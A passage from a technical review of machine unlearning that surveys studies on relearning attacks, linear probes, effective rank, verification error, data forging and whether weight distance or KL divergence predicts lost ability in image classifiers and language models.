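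Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, examined what happens in the other directions. They recorded the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B's feed-forward layers on the forget set and found that the first few principal components held the overwhelming majority of the variance. They then measured how far retraining reversed the effect of unlearning along each component $v_k$:

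$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o)\cdot v_k},$$

where $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the representations in the original, unlearned and retrained models. A value of 1 means complete reversal and 0 means none. Gradient ascent changed the dominant components most, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor components changed less and recovered less.

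Their theory, which treats the network as approximately linear in its weights, predicts that after $T$ retraining steps

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$ and $c$ is a constant. By the time a dominant component has recovered by 90%, one with a hundredth of its variance has recovered by only 2.3%.

If this is right, the mean PCA distance measures change along the two directions where retraining is most likely to reverse it, so the distance may return to near zero while lasting changes remain in other directions. Those changes do not necessarily affect utility. Yi-6B regained its GSM8K score after the collapse at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so any representations that remained displaced were not essential to solving those problems.

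Xiao and colleagues tested the idea by directing unlearning away from the dominant components. They started with MLP Breaking, which pushes feed-forward outputs away from their original directions. After unlearning, they retrained the model on part of the forget set and tested it on the rest, using questions about computer security. The original model scored 57.6%. With MLP Breaking alone, the retrained model scored 55.8%, and removing the dominant components from the loss lowered this only to 52.0%. An existing technique that removes them from the gradient instead lowered accuracy to 37.2%, and using both methods lowered it to 31.6%. MMLU stayed within half a point of the original in these last two cases. Dominant directions therefore seem to explain a good part of why forgotten material returns, although removing them from the loss alone had little effect.

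The mean PCA distance has a related problem with RMU. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction such as RMU's target typically has only about 2% of its length in any given plane. The distance would therefore show that the representations had moved, but almost nothing about where.

### Forgotten classes in readable features

A linear probe can test what information a layer still holds. Researchers freeze the network, feed it labelled inputs, and train a new linear classifier on the layer's hidden representations. If the probe can separate the classes, the representations still contain information that distinguishes them, even if the network's own output no longer shows it.

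Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, applied this test to image classifiers that had unlearned whole classes. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they also trained reference models without the forgotten images. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class in experiments where a ResNet-18 network had to forget one class of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

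| Model | CIFAR-10, own output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, own output | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| trained on random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.0 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 67.2 |
| retrained model | 0.0 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 85.2 |

After training on random labels, the CIFAR-10 classifier never identified the forgotten class correctly, but a probe on its hidden representations recovered almost all of the original accuracy. During unlearning, the classifier's accuracy on the class fell to nearly zero within a few steps, while the probe's accuracy barely changed.

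A probe reached 77.4% even on the retrained model, which had never seen the class, so high probe accuracy alone does not prove that the class is still in the network. Features that a network learns from cats and trucks also help to separate images of other things, and the probe learns the class from labelled examples. On CIFAR-10, therefore, only the random-label model's 15-point lead over the retrained model suggests remaining influence. On CIFAR-100, the random-label model's probe accuracy was below that of the retrained model.

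Gao and colleagues then develop methods that push probe accuracy below the retrained model's level. That might be useful for removing a capability, but it removes too much if unlearning means matching the retrained model.

The same study gives direct evidence that outputs can collapse without representation drift. Gao and colleagues repeated the unlearning but changed only the last layer. With random labels, the CIFAR-10 classifier again scored zero on the forgotten class. Its accuracy on the other classes was 93.4%, slightly better than the 92.9% after changing the whole network. The hidden representations did not change, so PCA similarity and CKA would be 1 and the mean PCA distance would be 0.

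Gao and colleagues explain this as a misalignment between features and classifier. In a well-trained classifier, the last layer's weights for a class point towards the average features of that class. They prove, for an idealised classifier whose features stay fixed, that gradient ascent turns the forgotten class's weights to point in the opposite direction. The weights for the other classes shift much less. The proof doesn't carry over directly to language models, which have a far larger output layer and predict many tokens in sequence, but it describes the kind of surface change that Xu and colleagues propose for reversible collapse.

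### Does rank loss explain lost ability?

Rank loss would be more worrying than a misaligned last layer, because later layers cannot undo it. Researchers usually measure it with the effective rank. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variances of the hidden representations along their principal components, and $p_k = \lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$ the share of the total variance along each. Then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

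The effective rank is 2 if the variance is split equally between two directions, 1.65 if the split is 80% and 20%, as in the four-prompt example, and 1 if all the variance is along one direction. Some researchers instead apply the formula to the singular values of a weight matrix, which gives numbers on a different scale.

Three studies from 2026 tested whether language models that lose rank in their hidden representations also lose ability. None of them involved unlearning, so they can show only whether the link holds for language models in general.

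For *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues trained 108 small OLMo-style models with 4 to 75 million weights outside the embeddings. They calculated the effective rank of each model's unembedding matrix, the last layer, which turns hidden representations into token scores. When they fine-tuned the models on Python code, how much the models forgot of their original training text was largely independent of this rank. The best models tended to have a high rank, but some low-rank models also performed well and some high-rank models performed badly.

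Training settings explain part of the overlap. Larger batches raised the effective rank without reliably improving performance, and weaker weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) lowered it with mixed effects. Still, the most extreme low-rank models degraded badly when Kulkarni and colleagues quantized them. The unembedding matrix is only one set of weights, and its rank correlated little with that of the final hidden representations. Those representations varied little between training settings and didn't explain the differences in performance either.

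Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, measured the rank of hidden representations directly. They restricted the weights in the linear layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B to three values each and trained the model to compensate. After this conversion, the MMLU accuracy of a linear probe on the last layer's representations had fallen from 43.8% to 26.7%, barely better than guessing, although the effective rank had only fallen from 557.5 to 538.9. Further fine-tuning raised the rank to 602.1, above its original value, but the probe's accuracy was still only 26.2%.

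This small study covers only one model, but its result is easy to understand. Effective rank measures how many directions the representations use, regardless of what varies along them. Random vectors, for example, have a high effective rank but contain no knowledge.

The third study also measured weight distance. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, trained versions of Qwen3-VL to operate simple web pages. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at a task and favours those that score above the group's average. The 4-billion-parameter model failed in two different ways, depending on the learning rate:

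| Training | Success rate | Mean relative L2 drift | Effective rank in a late layer | Most likely next token unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before GRPO | 49.1% | 0 | 9.2 | 100% |
| $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 33.3% | 0.0010–0.0011 | 1.2 | 7–50% |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0% | 0.0008–0.0010 | 13.9 | 0% |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ with a KL penalty | 49.1% | 0.0020 | – | 100% |

The complete failure moved the weights slightly less than the partial one and had a higher effective rank than the undamaged model. The difference in drift is too small to prove much because the two ranges touch. The last row is stronger evidence that distance is not a general sign of damage, because a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model preserved the success rate even though the weights moved about twice as far as in either failure.

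Gan and colleagues also tested which changes caused the failures by returning one group of weights at a time to its original values. On tasks of medium difficulty, the partly damaged model succeeded 11% of the time. Restoring the attention layers raised this to 37% and restoring the feed-forward layers to 40%, about the original level. Restoring the embeddings, which had moved most, raised it only to 14%, less than restoring randomly chosen weights did on average. For the model that failed completely, restoring any single group didn't help much, and only restoring all of them brought success back to 37%. Each figure comes from 35 attempts, so differences of a few points mean little.

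Rank loss was neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in behaviour. In the smaller model, it accompanied one kind of failure but was absent from a worse one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the late layer's effective rank fell from 13.6 to 1.9 at a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, yet the most likely next token stayed the same in 95% of cases. Much of the variation the layer lost evidently did not affect the model's top prediction.

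Unlearning could still be a special case. RMU is designed to pull forget-set representations towards a single point, and the irreversible models of Xu and colleagues may have lost many directions at once. Their measures can't show whether this happened, because a CKA near zero could result from severe rank loss or from representations that use as many directions as before in a completely different arrangement. Even severe rank loss need not be permanent, because the input text still contains the lost distinctions and retraining can change the early layers that erased them. A direct test would be to compare the effective rank of retain-set representations in the models that recovered and those that didn't.

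## Small-network experiments with a retrained model as the reference

A small image classifier trains within hours on a single graphics card, so researchers can retrain it without the forget set and see what perfect unlearning would have produced. They can then compare L2 drift, which is the distance from the original weights $\theta_0$ to the unlearned weights $\theta_u$, with the distance from $\theta_u$ to the retrained weights $\theta_r$. The second distance measures how far the unlearned model is from the ideal.

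If the retrained model lies at a distance $D$ from the original, the triangle inequality gives

$$\big|\,D - \|\theta_u - \theta_0\|\,\big| \;\le\; \|\theta_u - \theta_r\| \;\le\; D + \|\theta_u - \theta_0\|.$$

A model that has barely moved is about as far from the retrained model as the original was, but moving further does not necessarily help. In a space with millions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. If the original model is a distance $D$ from the retrained one, a drift of $d$ in an unrelated direction therefore increases that distance to about $\sqrt{D^2 + d^2}$. In the Llama-3.2-1B comparison by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, the weights drifted by 0.94 under gradient ascent and by 2.98 under retraining. The unlearned model is therefore at least 2.04 from the retrained one, and about 3.1 from it if the two moves were unrelated.

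### Verification error and a cheaper substitute

In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) call $\|\theta_u - \theta_r\|$ the verification error. As it shrinks to zero, the two models' outputs on any fixed set of inputs converge, but models with identical outputs can still have very different weights. Swapping the two hidden units of the two-word network, along with their output weights, changes no output but moves the weights by $\sqrt{24} \approx 4.9$, almost five times as far as the harmful edit does.

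Computing verification error requires the retrained model, and anyone who has that model could use it instead of the unlearned one. Thudi and colleagues therefore looked for a substitute by examining how one batch of examples affects training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on one small batch at a time. The batch's own gradient changes the weights directly, and a developer can approximately undo this by adding one gradient back. The batch also affects every later gradient, because training computes those gradients at different weights. Undoing this second effect exactly can take as much computation as retraining.

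The substitute, called the unlearning error, estimates the size of this second effect. After $i$ of $t$ steps, the weights have covered roughly a fraction $i/t$ of the distance that training will move them. A loss with greatest curvature $\sigma$ changes the gradient by at most $\sigma$ times the distance covered. Adding this up over all steps leads to

$$e = \eta^2\,\frac{\|w_t - w_0\|}{t}\,\sigma\,\frac{t^2 - t}{2},$$

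where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $w_0$ and $w_t$ are the weights before and after training, and $\sigma$ is an average over steps. (The derivation seems to call for $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$, since the distance moved already includes one factor of $\eta$. At a fixed learning rate this only rescales $e$.) The distance in this formula is how far training moved the weights, not how far unlearning did. Neither the deleted batch nor the unlearning method appears in it, so $e$ measures how hard a stretch of training is to undo.

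To test the substitute, Thudi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-19 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in 160 settings. They took a partly trained model, trained it further, and then unlearned the first batch of that further training by adding back its gradient. As the reference, they gave the same partly trained model the same further training without that batch. The correlation between unlearning error and verification error was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100.

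This is good evidence that $e$ can rank training set-ups, but the test was mild. The reference model had usually seen the same images earlier in its training, so it was not retrained from scratch. Both errors also grow with the number of steps, which alone would produce a correlation between them.

Because $e$ is proportional to the distance covered in training, a training method that moves the weights less should make later unlearning more accurate. Thudi and colleagues added a penalty on the standard deviation of the model's output scores for each input. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, and the penalty cut verification error from 4.35 to 0.57 while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. A stronger penalty reduced verification error only slightly more, to 0.48, and lowered accuracy to 85.0%.

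The image classifiers lost more accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a light penalty reduced ResNet-18's unlearning error by 23% and lowered its accuracy from 77.1% to 74.5%. The strongest penalty reduced the error by 91% but lowered accuracy to 34.7%. The model trained with that penalty hardly moved from its starting point, and it was easy to correct partly because it had learned little.

Thudi and colleagues also warn that verification error is noisy. Two training runs with the same starting weights and data order can still end at different weights, because rounding varies from run to run. A comparison with a single retrained model includes this noise. They also have no scale for judging whether an error is small enough. The distance between two retrained models would be a natural unit, since no unlearning method can be expected to come closer to a retrained model than another retrained model does.

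### Different data can produce the same weights

A more basic objection is that closeness in weights does not show which data a model learned from. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) explain that an SGD step uses only the average gradient of a batch, so a different batch with nearly the same average gradient can produce nearly the same step. A model trained on data that someone wants removed could therefore have almost the same weights as one trained without it. In their test with LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, substitute batches of 1,000 images reproduced single training steps to within about $10^{-6}$ in L2 distance.

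A developer could therefore present a training record that omits the deleted image but still leads to the existing weights, and claim that no unlearning was necessary. Thudi, Jia and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure that an auditor can check, not as a property of the final weights.

Later work disputes how easy the deception would be. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved that for linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume of inputs that reproduce a given gradient within a tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks at least in proportion to $\epsilon$. A sample of ordinary data is therefore very unlikely to contain such an input. They also cite experiments in which the errors of substitute batches usually exceeded ordinary hardware noise. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) shows that exact substitutes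 exist for one-layer networks if the inputs are unrestricted, but an auditor might notice such inputs.

The objection matters most when a developer has a reason to cheat. Researchers who trained both models know which data went into each. For them, it matters more that the right distance to move the weights can be zero, because the remaining data may be enough for a model to learn everything it learned from the deleted data.

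### When the right move is no move

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, analyse this situation for descent-ascent, their name for gradient ascent with a retain loss. In the simplest version of their model, there is one weight $w$, every example in either set has the loss $e^{-w}$, and training adds a small penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$. The original model minimises

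$$e^{-w} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2.$$

So does the retrained model, since removing some of many identical examples leaves the average loss unchanged. With $\lambda = 0.01$, both have $w = 3.39$. Descent-ascent instead minimises

$$e^{-w} - e^{-w} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2,$$

in which the data cancel and only the penalty remains. The weight shrinks to zero. Perfect unlearning would have an L2 drift of 0, while descent-ascent has a drift of 3.39 and erases everything the model knew.

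Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that the outcome can be even worse when the two sets are correlated but not identical. For a range of such data, the retrained model and the endpoint of descent-ascent lie on opposite sides of the original model. Each step towards the endpoint takes the model further from the retrained model, so stopping early only limits the harm.

They also compared the predictions of 100 unlearned and 100 retrained ResNet-9 classifiers on CIFAR-10. Most runs of gradient ascent and descent-ascent either left the predictions close to the original model's or broke the model. For one forget set, some descent-ascent runs brought the predictions closer to the retrained models' without breaking the model, but removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the computation of full retraining.

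A randomly chosen forget set is poorly suited to any method that tries to lower accuracy on it. The retrained model has not trained on those images, and they come from the same source as the test images, so it should classify both about equally well. For 500 random images, the chance that its forget-set and test accuracies differ by 10 percentage points or more is below 1 in 10,000, according to a bound in the paper. An experiment can distinguish forgetting from ordinary generalisation only if the retrained model misclassifies the forget set.

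### Forgotten images that come back

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) therefore used atypical images. Its main forget set was 500 CIFAR-10 aeroplane images that networks rarely classify correctly unless trained on them. A ResNet-18 trained on all the data learned these images, while one retrained without them classified only about half of them correctly.

Several unlearning methods also brought accuracy down to about half. One of them, SCRUB, pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's and keeps those on the retain set close. An attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data was about as accurate on the SCRUB model (51.6%) as on the retrained model (52.2%), where random guessing gives 50%.

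The difference appeared when Siddiqui and colleagues briefly trained the models further on the retain set alone. The retrained model still classified about half of the forget set correctly. Accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100% for the models unlearned with SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers, which turns the hidden representations of the forget set away from their original directions. The retain set contains none of the forgotten images, so the unlearned models must have kept information about them.

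These three methods moved the weights only a short distance. Two others, Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse, moved them further and resisted relearning better. Both continue training on the retain set while pulling all weights towards zero. The retrained model's weights were also far from the original's. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that a larger L2 drift predicts longer-lasting forgetting.

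The methods differ in many ways besides distance, so the ranking alone is weak evidence. A more direct test added a term that rewards distance from the original model while training on the retain set. Used as a second stage after SCRUB or Circuit Breakers, this training made forgetting considerably more durable. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of distance, because the added term also changes the direction of the update.

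### A straight path between two models

Siddiqui and colleagues also examined what lies between the original and unlearned models. They mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions,

$$\theta(a) = (1-a)\,\theta_0 + a\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1,$$

and measured accuracy at points along the way. If the loss stays low along the whole line, the two models have linear mode connectivity. If it rises in the middle, a loss barrier separates them.

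There was no barrier between the original model and SCRUB's, so further training could move the unlearned model back towards the original without passing through a region of poor performance on the retain set. This may be why the forgotten images returned so easily. The original and retrained models did have a barrier between them, even though both had started from the same random weights.

A barrier does not prove deletion, however, because one can also separate two models trained independently on the same data. Part of the barrier may come from the mixing itself, because the mixed networks used averages of the two models' batch-normalisation statistics, which may not match the activations that the mixed weights produce.

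Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT) trains for a high loss at the midpoint between the models. It created a larger loss barrier than other methods but moved the weights fairly little. On CIFAR-10, it resisted relearning less well than the methods that moved the weights further, and Siddiqui and colleagues judge L2 drift a more reliable predictor of resistance than the barrier. On CIFAR-100, though, CBFT was quite resistant. Rewarding distance also stopped protecting the model when they reused the same settings on the larger ResNet-34, so the ranking of methods is not stable either.

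### Adding distance with noise

The simplest of their new methods, Weight Distortion, adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then repairs the model by training it on the retain set. ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights, so the noise alone moves the model by

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{1.12 \times 10^7} \approx 67.$$

With so many weights, the chance variations average out, and nearly every draw gives this distance to within 0.1%. The repair then moves the weights again. If it moved them by 20 in an unrelated direction, for example, the total drift would be about 70.

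The noise added to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct moved it by 202, three times the small classifier's drift of 67, but with a tenth of the change per weight. A drift of 67 is therefore a much more severe change in the small classifier. Because the noise does not target the forget set, it presumably disrupts what the network learned from all its images, and the repair restores only what the network can relearn from the retain set.

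The table compares this method with Catastrophic Forgetting after different numbers of epochs (passes over the training data). All figures are percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10. The "further training" used only the retain set.

| Method | Unlearning epochs | Test images | Forget set | Test images after further training | Forget set after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 1 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 |
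| | 30 | 91.7 | 77.8 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| | 100 | 88.2 | 41.8 | 92.8 | 66.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 84.5 | 43.5 | 90.1 | 61.1 |
| | 100 | 86.0 | 45.8 | 89.6 | 58.6 |

Longer runs of Catastrophic Forgetting forgot more durably but lost more test accuracy. Weight Distortion achieved durable forgetting after a single epoch but started from a lower test accuracy. Across methods, too, those that best resisted relearning had the lowest test accuracy. Further training on the retain set recovered 4.6 of the points lost during 100 epochs of Catastrophic Forgetting, but Weight Distortion stayed about three points behind.

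### Small drift has two meanings

Researchers who study fine-tuning, as in RAFT, usually consider a small drift desirable because it suggests that the model has kept its general abilities. Siddiqui and colleagues see it as a problem because the model has kept what it was supposed to forget. Both interpretations can be correct for the same model, since the original weights hold both the wanted abilities and the unwanted data, and a model that stays close to those weights is likely to keep both.

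A large drift is just as ambiguous. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that larger weight changes accompany more durable forgetting in language models. A later section tests this link against utility. But a badly damaged model may also fail to relearn. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), some versions of Llama-3.1-8B regained little hazardous knowledge because their general behaviour had collapsed.

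A model's weights can end up far from the original ones without a loss of accuracy, as the retrained model shows. On Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs, Siddiqui and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 87.3% for the retrained model, against 83.2% for Weight Distortion and 83.7% for the method that rewards distance. Retraining reaches distant weights by learning from the retain set throughout. The other two methods push the model away from its original weights and try to preserve what it could do, either afterwards or at the same time.

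Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, separated change from improvement by looking at features, the patterns in a network's hidden representations that distinguish one input from another. They trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and removed 20 of its 100 classes. They ran each method 20 times, which reduces the problem of comparing with a single noisy retrained model. For each method, they measured how much of the retrained models' features was missing, on a scale where 0 means nothing was missing. They then froze the network and trained a new output layer to recognise 102 kinds of flowers.

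| Model | Missing features on flower images | Flower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| retrained | 0 | 90.3% |
| original | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| Influence Unlearning | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Representation Unlearning | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.4% |
| random labels | 0.160 | 75.5% |

Dolgova and colleagues tested eight methods, and none brought the model's features on these images closer to those of the retrained models than the original's were. Influence Unlearning, which estimates the effect of the deleted data and subtracts it, changed the features very little and lost no accuracy on flowers. But when they trained a new output layer on the retain set and half of the forget set, the resulting model behaved like the original and differed clearly from the retrained one on the forget set. The small change had preserved both the useful features and the unwanted ones. Random labels changed the features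 much more, without bringing them closer to those of the retrained models, and lost 14 points of accuracy on flowers.

They also tested whether the missing features caused the drop in flower accuracy. For SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set, restoring them recovered most of the lost accuracy, but adding random features did not.

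## Fine-tuning studies that compare weight distance with other predictors

The experiments with small classifiers showed that weight distance alone doesn't determine how much harm an update does. Researchers who study ordinary fine-tuning have compared weight distance with other predictors over many training runs. In their experiments, a model learns a new task and nobody tries to remove any data, so "forgetting" means the unwanted loss of old abilities, which corresponds to lost utility in unlearning. The results apply to unlearning only if removing knowledge damages old abilities in much the same way as adding it does.

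### A task with many right answers

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) investigated why a model loses fewer of its old abilities with reinforcement learning (RL) than with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT trains a model to reproduce supplied answers, while RL rewards it for correct answers it produces itself. Testing many explanations on language models would have taken too much compute, so they built a small task called ParityMNIST.

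The network receives an image of a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many different output distributions therefore reach 100% accuracy, much as a language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways.

The network has three layers and about half a million weights. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained it on 500 digits and 500 pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset, with one extra input that indicated whether each image showed a digit or clothing. Then they fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

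They used five training methods. Two were GRPO, with and without a penalty on KL divergence from the starting network. Two were SFT with arbitrary labels. One of these labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while the other chose randomly between 0 and 4 for even digits and between 1 and 5 for odd digits. The fifth was SFT with specially constructed "oracle" labels. They ran each method 60 times, once for each combination of 15 learning rates, two schedules, and one or two passes over the data. Including checkpoints saved during training, this produced about 500 networks per method.

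The choice of labels decides how far the network's predictions have to move. Suppose that the original network, shown a 4, gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2. It is already right, so it could keep its predictions and have a KL divergence of zero. If SFT with the single label 0 moves it to 0.96 for the digit 0 and 0.01 for each of the other four, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.96} + 0.8\log\frac{0.2}{0.01} = 2.08,$$

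although the network is no more accurate than before.

### How well each measurement predicted forgetting

For each candidate measurement, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to the results of all the methods together. The score $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a curve that predicts forgetting no better than the average does.

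| Measurement | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| total variation between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| activation change, L1 | 0.52 |

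The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes of all the weights. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the change to a weight matrix can stretch any input. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

Shenfeld and colleagues did not report a score for plain L2 weight drift. The 0.56 in their table for "L2 distance" is for output probabilities, not weights. Plain L2 drift gives large changes more influence than the L1 norm does, but unlike the spectral norm, it counts changes in every direction, so a score between 0.34 and 0.58 would not be surprising.

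KL divergence predicted forgetting best, even though Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on digits, the new task. They calculated the Fisher matrix from the clothing images on which they measured forgetting. For small updates, the Fisher-weighted distance tracks the KL divergence on those images, so it should have predicted forgetting well. Its low score suggests that many of the updates were too large for that relationship to hold.

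They also considered how many weights an update changes and the rank of the change. RL seemed to change only a few weights, but this was due to bf16 rounding. With 32-bit training, the sparsity disappeared and the networks performed identically. Every method's updates had full rank, so rank could not explain the differences either.

### A test that goes beyond correlation

The two arbitrary labellings led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but both fell on the same curve when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL divergence. They then constructed the oracle labels, which should cause as little KL divergence as perfect accuracy allows. For each image, they took the original network's probabilities, dropped the digits of the wrong parity, and scaled up the rest to add to 1. SFT with labels drawn from this distribution preserved more accuracy on clothing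 than RL did, and SFT on the answers of an RL-trained network matched RL. Forgetting therefore depended more on what the network learned to predict than on the training algorithm.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared the update at individual training steps with the gradient of the clothing loss. Steps that changed the KL divergence more also tended to point more in the direction that raises this loss. This agrees with the theory that the damage occurs through shared gradient directions, but it doesn't explain why a large change on digits should point that way, a question they leave open.

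KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting less closely in language models than in the small network, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. They published the scores of the other predictors only for the small network, so the paper doesn't show how much better KL divergence predicts forgetting than weight distance does in a language model.

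They compared hidden representations there on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, similarity to the original was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. Comparing how inputs resemble one another within each model can therefore distinguish a mild method from a harmful one, even though the plain distance between activations was a poor predictor in the small network.

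The KL rule does not transfer directly to unlearning. The forget set takes the place of the new task, and the update is meant to change the model's predictions on that set by a large amount. A developer would have to measure KL divergence on other text and decide which text to use.

### Later tests in language models

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the KL rule in two small language models. They compared GRPO, SFT on answers from a much larger model, and SFT on the starting model's own correct answers ("Self-SFT"). Each cell below gives the KL divergence from the original model on the new task, followed by the average loss of accuracy on other tasks in percentage points. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target.

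| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

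Over all 18 results, the correlation is 0.52. In every row, GRPO has the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the one with the larger KL divergence forgot less in four of the six rows. The raw values are also hard to compare between tasks. A divergence of 3.0 on MMLU came with a loss of 14 points, while one of 70.6 on Countdown came with no loss. KL divergence therefore identifies the method with the least forgetting here, but it is a poor guide to which kind of SFT causes more. Chen, Razin and colleagues estimated KL divergence from only 100 examples, so noise may account for some of the reversals.

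In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) used several methods to train two models on new facts from each of two document collections. KUP contains 5,000 invented news passages that contradict what the models know, and BioASQ contains 3,226 biomedical documents. The researchers correlated KL divergence on the training text with forgetting on IFEval and on hard mathematics problems.

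| Model | Training documents | Correlation with forgetting, IFEval | Correlation with forgetting, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues caution that each correlation rests on only six models. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation of +0.54 from six points is −0.48 to 0.94, and for −0.55 it is −0.94 to 0.47. Both intervals include zero, and they overlap from −0.48 to 0.47. BioASQ also caused less forgetting than KUP in most runs, which left less variation to predict. Despite the negative correlations, the study is better evidence that the KL rule is unreliable in small comparisons than that it is wrong.

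They also found that fine-tuning mostly harmed instruction following, mathematics and coding, which the models had acquired late in their training, and had little effect on several tests of general reasoning and knowledge. The correlation between a skill's gain from late training and its loss from fine-tuning was 0.83 or higher in three of the four models and 0.56 in Qwen3-8B. A predictor that gives one number for the whole update, such as weight distance or KL divergence on the training text, could not show a developer which of these skills would suffer.

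The choice of test inputs can reverse how methods rank by drift. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compared three ways of teaching a language model a series of tasks: merged LoRA, shared LoRA, and a memory keyed to short word sequences. On generic text, the memory changed the hidden representations least. Yet it raised the loss on old tasks by 0.305, about as much as shared LoRA (0.300) and nearly twice as much as merged LoRA (0.157). Drift measured on the old tasks' own inputs tracked the forgetting. This kind of memory is designed to respond to particular text, so drift measured on generic text barely reflects the change.

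This may also explain the mixed record of the KL rule. KL divergence on the new task can predict forgetting on old tasks only if predictions on both kinds of text tend to change together. They apparently do in a network with half a million shared weights, but the connection could be much weaker in a large model that learns biomedical facts.

### Drift forty times as large, with little harm

Evolution strategies (ES), which train a model without gradients, provide an extreme test of weight distance. ES makes several copies of the model, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, scores the copies on the task, and moves the model's weights in the direction of the noise from the copies that scored well.

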